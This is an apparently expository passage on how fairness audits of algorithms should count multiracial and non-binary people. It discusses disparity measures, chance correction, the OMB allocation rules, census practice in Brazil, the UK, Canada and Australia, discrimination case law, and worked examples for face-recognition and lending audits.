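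The formula's main weakness is that it uses only the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Wang and colleagues compare three groups with true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 with three others at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The largest gap is 0.7 in both cases, although the middle group fares much worse in the first. If the middle group were multiracial applicants, the auditor could add a row for them and the largest gap would still be 0.7 whether their rate was 0.2 or 0.6.

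A small gap between groups can also hide a stable ranking of them. In the income data, Wang and colleagues compared four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Four of the five fairness algorithms reduced the largest gap from 13.9 percentage points to between 2.8 and 6.7. But on average, every algorithm ranked the group with the most high earners above the group with the fewest. If many employers used such algorithms, the same people could be at a small disadvantage everywhere they applied. The researchers suggest reporting the groups' ranks alongside the gap.

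When an auditor adds a group and leaves the others unchanged, the largest gap between groups can only grow or stay the same. Splitting an existing group has the same effect, because the group's rate is an average of its parts' rates. This is not true of some other measures, as the example with the 1,250 applicants shows.

| Measure | Black and White left out | Stand-alone, 26 of 50 advanced | Stand-alone, 14 of 50 advanced |
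|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Average distance from the mean group rate | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| Mutual information | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0071 |

When the program advances 26 of the 50, adding their group increases the largest gap but slightly reduces the average distance from the mean. An auditor could truthfully report that disparity had gone up or down, depending on the measure.

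Mutual information is the measure behind a method by Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*. It measures how much a person's group tells an observer about the outcome, and is 0 when the two are unrelated:

mutual information = sum of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum covers every combination of group a and outcome b, so unlike the largest gap, it includes every group in the list. Larger groups have more weight, so a group of 50 people whose rate is close to the overall average barely affects it. Merging groups can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. The sum is hard to interpret because there is no familiar benchmark like 0.80 for deciding whether 0.0071 is too high. Monnier and colleagues designed the method for any number of groups, but in their test on income data they divided race into White and non-White.

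### How much of the gap is chance

A larger gap does not necessarily mean more unfairness. Suppose a program gives every applicant the same 0.50 chance of advancing. With 1,000 White and 200 Black applicants, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.03 between their rates of advancing. Adding a separate group of 50 applicants would raise the average largest gap between any two groups to about 0.08.

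Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of group differences, including the largest gap, tend to overestimate the true differences. The problem is worst when some groups are small, because their rates vary most by chance. The researchers can state the error exactly for the variance, which averages the squared distances of the group rates from their mean, dividing by one less than the number of groups:

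expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

A standard error measures how much a rate typically varies by chance. For a group of size n with selection rate r, its square is roughly r × (1 − r) ÷ n. With 26 of the 50 Black-and-White applicants advanced, the three observed rates have a variance of 0.0057 and an average squared standard error of 0.0021. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 0.0036, so chance may account for more than a third of the apparent variation. Nearly four fifths of the amount subtracted comes from the Black-and-White group.

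*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), a set of workshop slides, traces this subtraction to the statistician Cochran in 1954. The slides also warn against using uncorrected measures to compare different groupings, because each grouping may exaggerate the differences by a different amount. An auditor who compares the largest gaps under several counting rules is making this kind of comparison.

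Correcting for chance can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues analysed Adult, a widely used dataset on American incomes, in which some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people. The difference in a program's performance across groups was statistically significant by the usual measures but not by the corrected one. Their method also corrects for the random variation added by repeatedly resampling the data to estimate uncertainty.

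Dropping small groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues object that it could further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Correcting for the noise lets the auditor keep small groups in the summary.

When an audit's verdict changes under a different counting rule, the change may be due to chance. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines a similar problem in audits that compare several ways of making a program fairer and recommend one. Missing labels can change both the disparities and the recommendation. But the share of recommendations that change means little unless readers know how often they would change anyway through ordinary variation in the audit. The paper proposes nine items that auditors should report so that readers can distinguish the effect of missing labels from this variation. Auditors could do the same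 for counting rules by checking how often the verdict changes by chance when the rule stays the same.

### Merging groups is different from merging outcomes

Researchers can also simplify an audit by merging outcomes, for example by counting both students who dropped out and students who are still enrolled as "did not graduate". In their main experiments, Grazioso and colleagues merged outcomes but kept the groups the same in each comparison. Merging outcomes could make gaps look about 0.40 smaller, but that figure does not measure how much merging groups would hide.

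Their results are still informative about groups, because they also calculated the largest gap for different sets of groups, keeping all three outcomes separate. This gap is the largest difference between any two groups in how often the program predicted a given outcome.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Men and women | 0.23 |
| Students | International and other students | 0.17 |
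| Students | The four combinations | 0.48 |
| Adult | Men and women | 0.32 |
| Adult | White and non-White people | 0.15 |
| Adult | The four combinations | 0.35 |

In both datasets, the gap was largest with the four combined groups, as it mathematically had to be. It more than doubled for students but barely grew in Adult. Group size is one likely reason. International men were only 0.68% of the students, while non-White women, the smallest combined group in Adult, were 6.2% of that dataset. The researchers also split each dataset into ten parts, measured the gap in each part and averaged the results, so each measurement for students included only about a tenth of the international men. The increase for students, from 0.23 to 0.48, could reflect a serious problem for international men, chance, or both.

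The versions of the two datasets that the researchers used had no separate group for multiracial or non-binary people. To measure what merging these people with other groups hides, a researcher would need data that identify them and would have to change the counting rule while keeping the program and its outcomes the same.

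## Whether multiracial people should join existing groups or stand alone

From 2000 to 2024, the US government had an official rule for counting multiracial people when it enforced civil-rights law. The 2000 census was about to let people mark several races, but enforcement agencies still needed to compare minority groups with White people. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Aggregation and Allocation of Data on Race* (2000), also called Bulletin 00-02, therefore allocated each multiracial person to an existing single-race category.

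### The federal allocation rule

Companies and schools often send agencies totals, not individual records, so OMB first decided which totals to collect. The list had the five single races, the four most commonly reported pairs of races, and any other combination that made up more than 1% of the relevant population. Everyone else went into a "balance" category. For example, OMB expected that people who were both Asian and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander might pass the 1% threshold in Hawaii.

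Agencies then allocated the answers as follows:

1. A person who reported one race stayed in that category.
2. A person who reported White and one minority race went into the minority category.
3. For a person who reported two or more minority races, the category depended on the reason for the analysis. If someone had filed a complaint, the agency used the race on which the complainant said the discrimination was based. If the agency was looking for a pattern across many decisions, it repeated the analysis with these people in each of their minority groups.

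The 601st applicant, who ticked Black and White, would have counted as Black. An applicant who ticked Black and Asian would have been harder to place. Suppose an employer advances 200 of 400 White applicants, 41 of 100 Black applicants, 46 of 100 Asian applicants, and 4 of another 20 who ticked both Black and Asian. If the agency counts those 20 as Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75, below the four-fifths benchmark. If it counts them as Asian, the ratios are 0.82 for Black applicants and 0.83 for Asian applicants, both above the benchmark. OMB told agencies to run both analyses but gave no rule for deciding between them.

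OMB wanted a method that did not split people into fractions, count them twice or choose arbitrarily between two minority groups. The result for Black-and-White people resembles the "one-drop rule", under which Americans classified anyone with a known Black ancestor as Black, a practice social scientists call hypodescent. Slaveholders and segregationists used it to deny people rights, whereas OMB wanted to keep monitoring discrimination against them.

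OMB rescinded Bulletin 00-02's allocation rule in March 2024 when it issued the current standard, which has been in effect since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The new standard requires all seven categories in a table to be treated alike. That is hard to reconcile with the old rule, under which a person who ticked Black and White was always counted as Black and not as White. Private auditors may still allocate people this way, but they can't cite current federal guidance for it.

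### Brazil and the United Kingdom

Brazil's census asks people to choose one of five categories, which translate as White, Black, brown, yellow (for people of East Asian origin) and Indigenous. Many people who choose "brown" have mixed ancestry. Several government policies group people in the brown category with Black people. The Racial Equality Statute of 2010 defines the country's Black population as everyone who identifies as Black or brown, and a 2012 law reserves places at federal universities for Black, brown and Indigenous students.

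In the 2022 census, about 45% of Brazilians chose brown and 10% chose Black. Brown people therefore make up about four fifths of the two groups combined, and the combined averages mostly reflect their outcomes. If a lender treated people with the darkest skin much worse than others, an auditor who used only the combined group could miss it. But the form records the two groups separately, so the auditor can also report each one.

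Many Brazilian universities also have panels that check whether applicants for reserved places look Black or brown. Ancestry alone is not enough, because discrimination is thought to depend on appearance. However, having a brown category does not show that mixed people escape discrimination. Lam-Hine, Forthal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asking MultiCrit Questions* that racism persists in Brazil, even though the country built a national identity around racial mixture.

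Since 2001, the census in England and Wales has had a "Mixed" heading with four boxes: White and Black Caribbean, White and Black African, White and Asian, and any other mixed background. About 1.7 million people, or 2.9% of the population, chose one of them in 2021. An auditor who publishes only the main headings pools all four boxes, but one who keeps the boxes can report people who are White and Asian separately from people who are White and Black. Someone who is Black and Asian is still counted under "any other mixed background". People may choose only one box, so a person with one Black and one White parent who ticks "Caribbean" under the Black heading counts as Black, and the form does not record the White parent's background.

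### The case for merging

The main argument for counting multiracial people in existing groups is that discrimination usually depends on what other people see. *Discrimination in the 21st Century* (Leslie and Masuoka, 2023) reviews research on how Americans classify mixed-race faces. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants judged computer-generated faces that ranged from White to Black or from White to Asian. Participants required a larger share of White features to see a face as White than of minority features to see it as minority. The share of minority features they required was smaller for part-Black faces than for part-Asian faces.

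If recruiters see many Black-and-White applicants as Black, those applicants will face the same prejudice as other Black applicants, and counting them together groups people whom recruiters treat alike. The argument for counting them together is weaker for Asian-and-White applicants, because observers less readily see them as minorities.

Observers also judge race by cues other than the face, such as clothing. In another experiment that Leslie and Masuoka describe, participants more often classified a racially ambiguous person as Black when the person was dressed as a janitor, and as White when dressed for business. The same applicant could therefore be treated differently in different settings, which no fixed allocation rule can capture.

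Merging also keeps minority groups from shrinking in official data. North Carolina and Florida added a "Multiracial" box to their voter registration forms. Leslie and Masuoka argue that this has probably caused a major undercount of registered minority voters, which could affect how states draw electoral districts. American universities let students report several races but send the federal government only a combined total for "two or more races". The government therefore cannot count those students in the groups they reported, even though the universities have the details.

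In an audit, a smaller group also has a less certain selection rate. If 50 of 250 applicants who ticked Black move to a separate category, the margin of error for the remaining 200 grows by about 12%. The loss of precision is far greater for American Indian and Alaska Native people, because most of them also identify with another group. Removing four fifths of them would more than double the margin of error. Counting people in every group they tick avoids this loss, so the argument is strongest against schemes that put each person in only one group.

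### What discrimination cases show

Tanya Hernández, a law professor at Fordham University, reviewed lawsuits by multiracial people and concluded that they mostly face the same discrimination as other minorities. In *Multiracials and Civil Rights*, she argues that the hostility in these cases was directed at people for being non-White, and that concern about racial mixture itself was much rarer. According to Leslie and Masuoka's summary of her findings, the mistreatment in the overwhelming majority of cases centred on the plaintiff's minority background, which was almost always Black.

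She concludes that courts should enforce existing civil-rights law and do not need a new law for multiracial people. Treating such a plaintiff as Black also lets lawyers draw on many earlier rulings about discrimination against Black people. Fordham Law School's *A Difference in Discrimination?* (2018) describes a panel on the book at which the federal judge Raymond Lohier agreed, saying that in such a case "I wouldn't look at the 'multi' part", but at the "racial" part.

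Hernández found two successful cases in which the plaintiff suffered discrimination for being mixed. In one of them, *Moore v. Board of Education of Harford County*, a Black teacher repeatedly insulted a Black-and-White student about his mixed heritage, called him "a confused person" and injured him in a headlock. Counting this student as Black would hide the reason for the abuse, and might even make it seem that race played no part, since the teacher was Black too.

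Nancy Leong, another law professor, argues in *Judicial Erasure of Mixed-Race Discrimination* (2010) that courts overlook this kind of discrimination. She lists prejudices about mixed people that differ from those about people of a single race, such as seeing them as polluted or confused, as trying to pass for another race, or as claiming a minority identity to gain an advantage. When plaintiffs complain of such treatment, she says, courts recast the complaint as one about a single, familiar race.

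Mitchell's *A Class of One* quotes a hypothetical case from Leong. An Asian man's co-workers call him an anti-Asian slur and mock the shape of his eyes, but the court's opinion begins by saying he claims discrimination because he is Hispanic. The label is obviously wrong, and the facts no longer make sense under it. Leong thinks a multiracial plaintiff may feel the same way when a court calls them Black.

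In *Fluid Identity Discrimination*, Eisenstadt describes cases from Virginia, Texas and Minnesota in which courts noted that plaintiffs called themselves biracial or multiracial, then described them simply as Black. Some courts did this even though the harassing remarks seemed to target the plaintiff's mixed background.

It can also be unclear whom a multiracial plaintiff should be compared with. Plaintiffs often try to prove discrimination by pointing to a comparator, a person of another race in a similar position whom the employer treated better. In *Walker v. Colorado*, the plaintiff described himself as of Black, Native American, Jewish and Anglo descent, which raised the question of whether his comparator should be White, Black or something else. The court dismissed the case for other reasons without settling the question. An auditor who compares multiracial applicants with a reference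 group has the same problem in choosing that group.

Hernández's review is good evidence that multiracial people often suffer discrimination as members of a minority group, but weaker evidence that discrimination for being mixed is rare. Few people sue, and the lawyers of those who do have reason to present a case in terms that judges already recognise. If Leong is right about the courts, they will also discourage people from claiming discrimination for being mixed, which lowers the number of such cases. But her argument rests on a small number of cases, which cannot establish that such discrimination is common.

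Both scholars focus on how the discriminator sees the victim. Leong would have courts ask whether a plaintiff fared worse than people whom the discriminator saw as racially different. The two disagree mainly about how often discriminators treat "mixed" as a category of its own.

Discriminators sometimes target people for a race that is not theirs. Scientific American's *What Racial Discrimination Will Look Like in 2060* describes Nathanial Burrage, a Black-and-White man whose co-workers harassed him as if he were Mexican. A court dismissed his claim because he was not Mexican or Hispanic. An audit based on Burrage's own answers could count him as Black, White, both or multiracial, but his treatment would not reveal hostility to Mexicans under any of these categories.

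Other scholars propose changing how the law classifies multiracial plaintiffs. Fernandes (2013), in *Antidiscrimination Law and the Multiracial Experience*, wants multiracial people to be a separate protected category. *Multiracial Work*, a law review comment, would let plaintiffs choose how to describe their race. Mitchell would let each multiracial plaintiff count as a "class of one", but concedes that a plaintiff may still win even if the court misidentifies their race. These last two ideas don't transfer to audits because an auditor, unlike a court judging one person's case, needs a group large enough to calculate a rate.

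Audits can, however, help settle whether multiracial people are treated worse for being mixed, a question court cases cannot resolve. If Black-and-White applicants fare about as badly as Black applicants, merging the two groups loses little information, and the result fits Hernández's account. If they fare worse than both Black and White applicants, the decision-maker may be penalising people for being mixed. If their results fall in between, some may be passing as White, or they may have higher incomes on average than Black applicants. Auditors can make these comparisons only if the data keep Black-and-White applicants separate.

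### One multiracial group or several

The argument for a single multiracial group is that its members share some experiences, whatever their backgrounds. Lam-Hine and colleagues, all multiracial epidemiologists, describe people having to defend their racial identity to relatives and classmates. They use the term monoracism for a form of racism that favours people with a single racial identity. A separate category can make such problems visible and attract research on them.

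For other kinds of discrimination, the differences within the group are large. Leslie and Masuoka used a 2015 Pew Research Center survey that asked about discrimination in the previous year. "Black-White" describes anyone whose parents belong to those two groups, whether or not the person identifies as multiracial. The last column shows the average number of kinds of mistreatment people reported, out of five.

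| Group | People | Unfairly stopped by police | Unfairly treated by an employer | Slurs or jokes | Average number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,122 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Black | 508 | 9% | 11% | 11% | 0.49 |
| Asian | 256 | 2% | 8% | 13% | 0.37 |
| Black-White | 187 | 12% | 8% | 17% | 0.59 |
| Asian-White | 120 | 3% | 1% | 15% | 0.28 |
| American Indian-White | 790 | 3% | 4% | 11% | 0.30 |

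In the survey, Black-White people were four times as likely as Asian-White people to report an unfair police stop. Pooling all six mixed groups by sample size gives a rate of about 6%, half the rate for Black-White people. An audit of policing that used a single "multiracial" category would therefore hide how often Black-White people report unfair stops.

The single-race group that a multiracial group most resembles can also change with the kind of treatment. Asian-White people resembled White people in reports of unfair treatment by employers but were closer to Asian people in reports of slurs and jokes, so no single allocation rule would fit both columns. These are people's own accounts, and some of the samples are small. The 1% of Asian-White people who reported unfair treatment by an employer is about one person, and the difference between 12% and 9% for police stops could easily be chance.

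Incomes also vary widely among multiracial people. Among people aged 25 and over in the 2019 American Community Survey, the median income was $40,400 for those who were Asian and White and $22,000 for those who were American Indian and Black. This $18,400 gap is wider than the largest gap between single-race groups in Leslie and Masuoka's figures, which is $15,300, between White and American Indian people.

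Leslie and Masuoka therefore recommend against treating mixed-race people as one group. They also warn against always assigning them to a minority group, a practice that becomes more arbitrary as more people belong to two minorities.

An auditor could instead report specific combinations, such as Black and White or Asian and White. But the seven current federal categories allow 120 combinations, and most would contain very few people. The auditor could report only the combinations that meet the 1% threshold from Bulletin 00-02 and pool the rest, but that would pool even Black-and-White people, who make up about 0.9% of the US population.

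The other option is an overlapping count, which keeps small minority groups as large as possible and does not require the auditor to guess which race matters most. But an overlapping count alone does not show how multiracial people fare, because it mixes their results into those of larger groups. An auditor can solve this by adding rows for the common combinations of races.

Leslie and Masuoka describe people who are American Indian and White as resembling White people in several ways, but this group's median income of $26,500 was closer to the $21,400 of American Indian people than to the $36,700 of White people. Counting them as American Indian makes a small group much larger, but it also raises the group's average income, which could make the disadvantage of people who are only American Indian look smaller. A table with an overlapping total and a single-race row shows both the larger group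 and the income of people who are only American Indian.

### Matching the groups to the suspected cause

Health care researchers face the same problem and have a more systematic answer. Lam-Hine and colleagues recommend reporting each multiracial subgroup separately whenever possible. Researchers can plan for this by recruiting more people from small groups or combining several years of data. If the subgroups are still too small, the default is to combine them into a single "Multiracial" category.

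Lam-Hine and colleagues allow exceptions to a separate multiracial category, depending on the study's topic. Researchers may keep everyone who reports an American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander identity in those groups, because a separate category would remove so many of their members. Some people call the erasure of these populations from statistics "data genocide". In studies of anti-Black racism, researchers may count multiracial Black people as Black, since that racism has long targeted them too. Lam-Hine and colleagues advise consulting members of the groups concerned before deciding.

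Sarah Forthal, one of the co-authors, later turned these exceptions into a general method. In *A Mechanism-Driven Approach to Categorizing Multiracial Participants in Biomedical Research* (2025), she argues that no grouping is best for every study. She recommends that researchers first state what they think causes a disparity, then decide which part of a person's racial background matters to that cause. A committee commissioned the paper as an appendix to *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research*, a 2025 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The paper's views are Forthal's and not necessarily the committee's.

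| Suspected cause | Suggested group for multiracial people | Forthal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of acceptance of one's racial identity | One multiracial group, regardless of Hispanic origin | Multiracial people of many backgrounds report exclusion |
| Racial discrimination | Every group they report | People can face discrimination for each part of their background |
| Unmet need for psychiatric treatment | Their most advantaged group | Multiracial Americans get treatment at rates similar to White Americans |
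| Chronic illness | Every group they report, plus a multiracial group | Some risks are shared with single-race groups and some are distinct |
| Childhood adversity, trauma and economic hardship | Their most disadvantaged group | These often result from disadvantage passed down through generations |

Whether a study places multiracial people in existing groups or counts them separately can change its findings. Forthal cites research on men living with HIV in which the classification of multiracial participants determined whether the researchers observed a difference in stigma between Black and White men.

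The method's main strength is that it makes researchers explain a choice they often make out of habit. Readers of an audit could then see why the auditor counted Black-and-White applicants as Black and judge whether the reason is convincing.

An auditor often doesn't know the cause of a disparity in advance, and finding it may be the purpose of the audit. Forthal's example of psychiatric treatment places multiracial people with White people because the two groups have similar rates of treatment. If an auditor groups people by outcomes in this way, multiracial people who fare well will raise the advantaged group's average, so the grouping will partly produce the disparity that the auditor reports.

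Research on multiracial people is also scarce. Lam-Hine and colleagues found 958 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with a racial or ethnic group in the title, and only two of these named multiracial people. Without better evidence, two auditors could suspect different causes, group people differently, and reach different results from the same data. They can limit this by choosing the main grouping before they see the outcomes and also publishing results for at least one alternative grouping.

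### A face-recognition audit

Face-recognition software compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. It can fail to match two pictures of one person or wrongly match pictures of different people. If an auditor suspects that the software makes more errors on darker skin because its developers trained it mostly on lighter faces, then under Forthal's approach the auditor should group people mainly by skin tone and facial features, because the software compares photographs and does not use the racial categories people ticked on a form.

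A "Black and White" group would be too varied for this purpose. If the software failed to match 10 of 500 lighter-skinned Black-and-White people (2%) and 50 of 500 darker-skinned ones (10%), the group's overall error rate would be 6%, which describes neither half. Counting all 1,000 people as Black would have the same weakness.

Studies that Leslie and Masuoka review found that observers take longer to classify mixed-race faces and disagree about them more often. The janitor experiment also suggests that clothing can affect how people label race. An auditor who asks people to label the photographs by race should therefore use several raters and crop the pictures to the face, or measure skin tone directly.

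Self-reported race is still useful for checking whether skin tone causes the errors. If Black-and-White people have the same error rate as Black people and White people with similar skin tone, skin tone probably explains most of the difference. If their error rate is higher, the software may be less accurate on combinations of features that were rare in its training pictures. An auditor who collected only skin tone could not distinguish these two cases.

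Each wrong match involves two people, so auditors must also decide whom to compare multiracial people with. Software is more likely to confuse people who look alike, so auditors often compare photographs of different people from the same racial group. If they compare Black-and-White people only with one another, they will miss cases where the software confuses them with people who are only Black or only White. The test should compare Black-and-White people with all three groups.

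### A lending audit

Lenders can treat applicants differently for several reasons, and how an auditor should group applicants depends on the reason. If a loan officer meets applicants in person, the most relevant category is the race the officer perceives. American mortgage records usually contain the race applicants report instead, so the auditor has to use that as a substitute.

For discrimination of this kind, Forthal suggests an overlapping count without a multiracial group, because most questionnaires about discrimination do not ask about mistreatment aimed at people for being mixed. A lending audit does not have this problem, since the records show a rejected application whatever the officer's motive. The auditor can therefore add a row for each common combination of races and look for the kind of discrimination that Leong describes.

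Now suppose that a program makes the decision from income, debts and credit history, without any information about race. A disparity could then result from economic disadvantage that families have passed down. Forthal's table would place Black-and-White applicants with Black applicants, but median income among people aged 25 and over was $25,000 for Black people, $32,600 for Black-and-White people and $36,700 for White people. Merging the first two groups would probably raise the Black approval rate and make the disparity look smaller. The auditor should report Black-and-White applicants separately, at least alongside the merged figure.

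The mix of racial combinations among applicants also differs from the mix in the population. In the 2019 survey, half of Black-and-White people were 14 or younger, while the median age of people who were American Indian and White was 35. A pooled multiracial group of adult borrowers will therefore contain a smaller share of Black-and-White people than census totals suggest. As those children grow up, the group's approval rate could change even if lenders treat every combination as before.

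An auditor can build these groups from the applicants' original answers in the mortgage records. The ready-made race column in the public files is less suitable. One of its values, "2 or more minority races", does not cover someone who is Black and White. Another, "Joint", covers applications in which one borrower is White and the other belongs to a minority, even if neither is multiracial.

Comparing applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories can help the auditor narrow down the cause. If Black-and-White applicants are still approved less often than both Black and White applicants in similar financial positions, inherited disadvantage is a less likely explanation, and the auditor should examine how the lender handled their applications. If the difference disappears, the lender may still be relying on a measure, such as credit history, that reflects earlier discrimination.

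## Whether non-binary people should join existing groups or stand alone

An auditor who counts a Black-and-White applicant in either the Black or the White row of a results table is at least partly right, and an overlapping count, which puts the person in both rows, solves much of the problem for race. A non-binary applicant may fit neither the men's row nor the women's, in which case an overlapping count would put them in two wrong rows. It could suit people who describe themselves as partly a man or partly a woman, but an auditor can't identify them from a form with a single "non-binary" box.

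An allocation rule is also harder to justify for non-binary people than for multiracial people. The old federal rule for race could place a person in one of the groups they had ticked, but the answer "non-binary" has no component groups to choose from. Using the sex recorded at birth instead would class non-binary people by a label that many of them reject. National statistics offices that wanted to publish only two groups have therefore assigned non-binary people to one of them at random.

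### Canada's "men+" and "women+"

Statistics Canada collects gender in three categories but usually publishes two. Girard and Ménard (2025), in *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information*, describe how the agency combines them. All men, whether transgender or cisgender (having a gender that matches the sex recorded at birth), go into "men+", and all women go into "women+". Software then places each non-binary person in one of the two groups at random. According to footnotes in Statistics Canada's *Filling the gaps* (2022), each group includes "some non-binary persons".

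Non-binary people can be assigned at random to men+ or women+, with chances that follow the local proportions of men and women. In an invented example from Girard and Ménard, a region has 40 men and three non-binary people, and the percentages imply 75 women. Each non-binary person therefore has a 40/115, or 34.8%, chance of joining men+. In the draw they show, two join men+ and one joins women+, so the region has 42 people in men+ and 76 in women+.

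The agency does this to protect confidentiality. If a table for a small town listed 40 men, 75 women and 118 people in total, anyone could subtract to find that three residents were non-binary. If it also listed incomes, readers might learn what those three people earn. The agency could blank out the revealing numbers, but it would also have to blank out others to prevent readers from recovering them by subtraction. Men+ and women+ add up to the total, so this kind of suppression is unnecessary, and Girard and Ménard consider the result more inclusive. A fixed rule, such as counting every non-binary person as a woman, would protect people less well, because a reader who knew the number of women from another source could work out the number of non-binary people.

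Girard and Ménard exclude sex at birth from the draw. They concede that using it would make statistical sense, because it is strongly correlated with gender, but they think leaving it out is more prudent and respectful. They also distinguish the draw from imputation. If someone leaves the gender question blank, staff first impute man, woman or non-binary, and only then recode the non-binary records.

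Statistics Canada has extended the method from the census to its surveys. Girard and Ménard expect most surveys to publish three categories only at the national level. Surveys must offer a non-binary option even if no published table will include it, partly because people are more willing to answer a form with an option that fits them. Researchers in the agency's secure data centres can see both versions of the variable but may publish only one.

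Statistics Canada's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025) lists detailed figures on transgender and non-binary people among the data gaps that users report most often. Girard and Ménard call their own rules "quite strict" and expect that the rules may loosen, as the agency's rules on same-sex couples did.

### Australia's 2021 census

Australia also used a random draw in 2021, but for a question about sex. The census form offered "male", "female" and "non-binary sex", and had no question on gender. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Non-binary sex in the 2021 Census* (2022), the bureau kept the male or female answer of anyone who had also ticked "non-binary sex". It allocated people who had ticked only "non-binary sex" to male or female at random.

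In Australia's 2021 census, 43,220 people, or 0.17% of the population, chose the "non-binary sex" option. In its *Analysis of non-binary sex responses in the 2021 Census* (2022), the Australian Bureau of Statistics judged the data too poor to use because people had understood the term in different ways. The number measured neither gender nor variations in physical sex characteristics. Australia's draw therefore replaced an answer that nobody could interpret, whereas Canada's hides a meaningful one in small areas. Some Australian researchers still objected that moving non-binary people into male and female limited those people's ability to influence policy and the distribution of public money, as reported in Scimex's *The 2021 Census 'straight-washed' data and marginalised Aussies with diverse genders*.

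For the August 2026 census, the Australian Bureau of Statistics added a separate gender question for people aged 16 and over. The options are man, woman, non-binary, another term and "prefer not to answer". The older question now covers sex recorded at birth, and the bureau still plans to publish it mostly as male or female. If someone answers the sex question only with "another term", a statistical process will assign them to male or female.

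That box may again combine different groups of people. On the form, it is only for people whose birth registration said something other than male or female, but according to LGBTIQ+ Health Australia, the bureau also recommends it to transgender and gender-diverse people who are uncomfortable with the question. The gender question doesn't have this problem, and Equality Australia expects the first results from that question in mid-2027.

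### Random allocation in a small audit

In a pool of 10,000 applicants with 14 non-binary people, randomly assigning those 14 to the men's or women's group would barely change the comparison between the two. In a small pool, it can change the audit's result. Suppose a program advances 20 of 40 men, 16 of 40 women and none of four non-binary applicants, and the auditor tosses a coin to assign each of the four to a group.

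| Non-binary applicants placed in women+ | Probability | Women+ rate | Men+ rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 16/40 = 0.400 | 20/44 = 0.455 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 16/41 = 0.390 | 20/43 = 0.465 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 16/42 = 0.381 | 20/42 = 0.476 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 16/43 = 0.372 | 20/41 = 0.488 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16/44 = 0.364 | 20/40 = 0.500 | 0.73 |

The program has a 5 in 16 chance of falling below the four-fifths benchmark, although its decisions are the same in every row. Counting each non-binary applicant as half a person in each group removes the randomness and gives a ratio of 0.80. Neither method shows that the program rejected all four non-binary applicants.

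Statistics Canada designed its method to protect privacy in published tables. An auditor with lawful access to the records doesn't need that protection while calculating, so they can compute every rate from the original three categories and recode only the tables they release.

### Pooling women and non-binary people

Some diversity programmes and surveys combine "women and non-binary people" into one group and compare it with men. This lets them include non-binary people in a group large enough to report when there are too few to report separately.

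| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Non-binary people | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Women and non-binary people | 220 | 94 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

Combining the groups adds little precision. Adding 20 people to 200 narrows the margin of error by about 5%, and where non-binary people are 0.14% of the pool, the improvement is too small to notice. The combined ratio of 0.85 looks acceptable and hides the non-binary group's 0.40. Combining can also understate women's disadvantage. If the program had advanced 16 of the 20 non-binary applicants, the combined ratio would be 0.96, and women's disadvantage would look about a third of its real size.

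Pooling non-binary people with women assumes that both groups are at a disadvantage for the same reason. This is partly plausible when a manager takes a non-binary employee for a woman. But one taken for a man may escape sexism against women and instead face what Dong and Wang call oppositional sexism, for not fitting expectations about gender. The pooled group also leaves out transgender men, who are men but may face the same hostility. And its name can suggest that being non-binary is a way of being a woman, which Canada's random split avoids.

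An auditor who suspects that a decision-maker favours men over everybody else can test this by comparing men with all other applicants, as long as the file keeps the groups in separate rows.

### A separate row and its limits

Only a stand-alone group can show that a program treats non-binary people worse than both men and women. This is worth checking because Girard and Ménard cite a large Canadian survey from 2018 that found significant differences in victimisation, discrimination and mental health according to whether people were transgender or non-binary. The group will also be larger in some applicant pools than national averages suggest. In Canada's 2021 census, 0.33% of people aged 15 and over were transgender or non-binary, but Burnaby Now gives 0.85% for those aged 20 to 24, so a company that hires recent graduates should expect the higher figure.

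A separate row for non-binary people will still describe a varied group. Statistics Canada's definition of non-binary includes people who are agender (having no gender), people whose gender is fluid, and some who are Two-Spirit, an Indigenous term. If a recruiter advances 50% of the non-binary applicants taken for men and 20% of those taken for women, and the two groups are the same size, the row will show a rate of 35%. That rate describes neither group. An auditor with enough non-binary people in the data could also ask them how others usually see them.

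A non-binary row also leaves out transgender men and transgender women, who made up 59% of the transgender and non-binary people in the Canadian count. An auditor who wants to know how they fare has to identify them separately.

Wrong answers are another difficulty when a group is very small, because mistakes by everyone else can outnumber its real members. The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026), from the network of statisticians in British government departments, warns about this for people with variations of sex characteristics, also known as intersex people. The same problem affects counts of non-binary people. If 14 of 10,000 applicants are non-binary and one in a thousand of the others ticks the non-binary box by accident, the non-binary row will contain about 24 people, of whom about 10 will be men or women.

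Publishing a small group can also expose its members. Suppose a department has 31 men, 28 women and one non-binary employee, and promotes 15 of the men and 12 of the women. A row for the non-binary employee would reveal whether that person was promoted. Leaving out the row is not enough, because anyone who knows that the department has 60 staff and promoted 27 can work out by subtraction that the missing person was not promoted. Such exposure can put people in danger, and Girard and Ménard give the higher risk of violence against transgender and non-binary people as one reason for Canada's caution.

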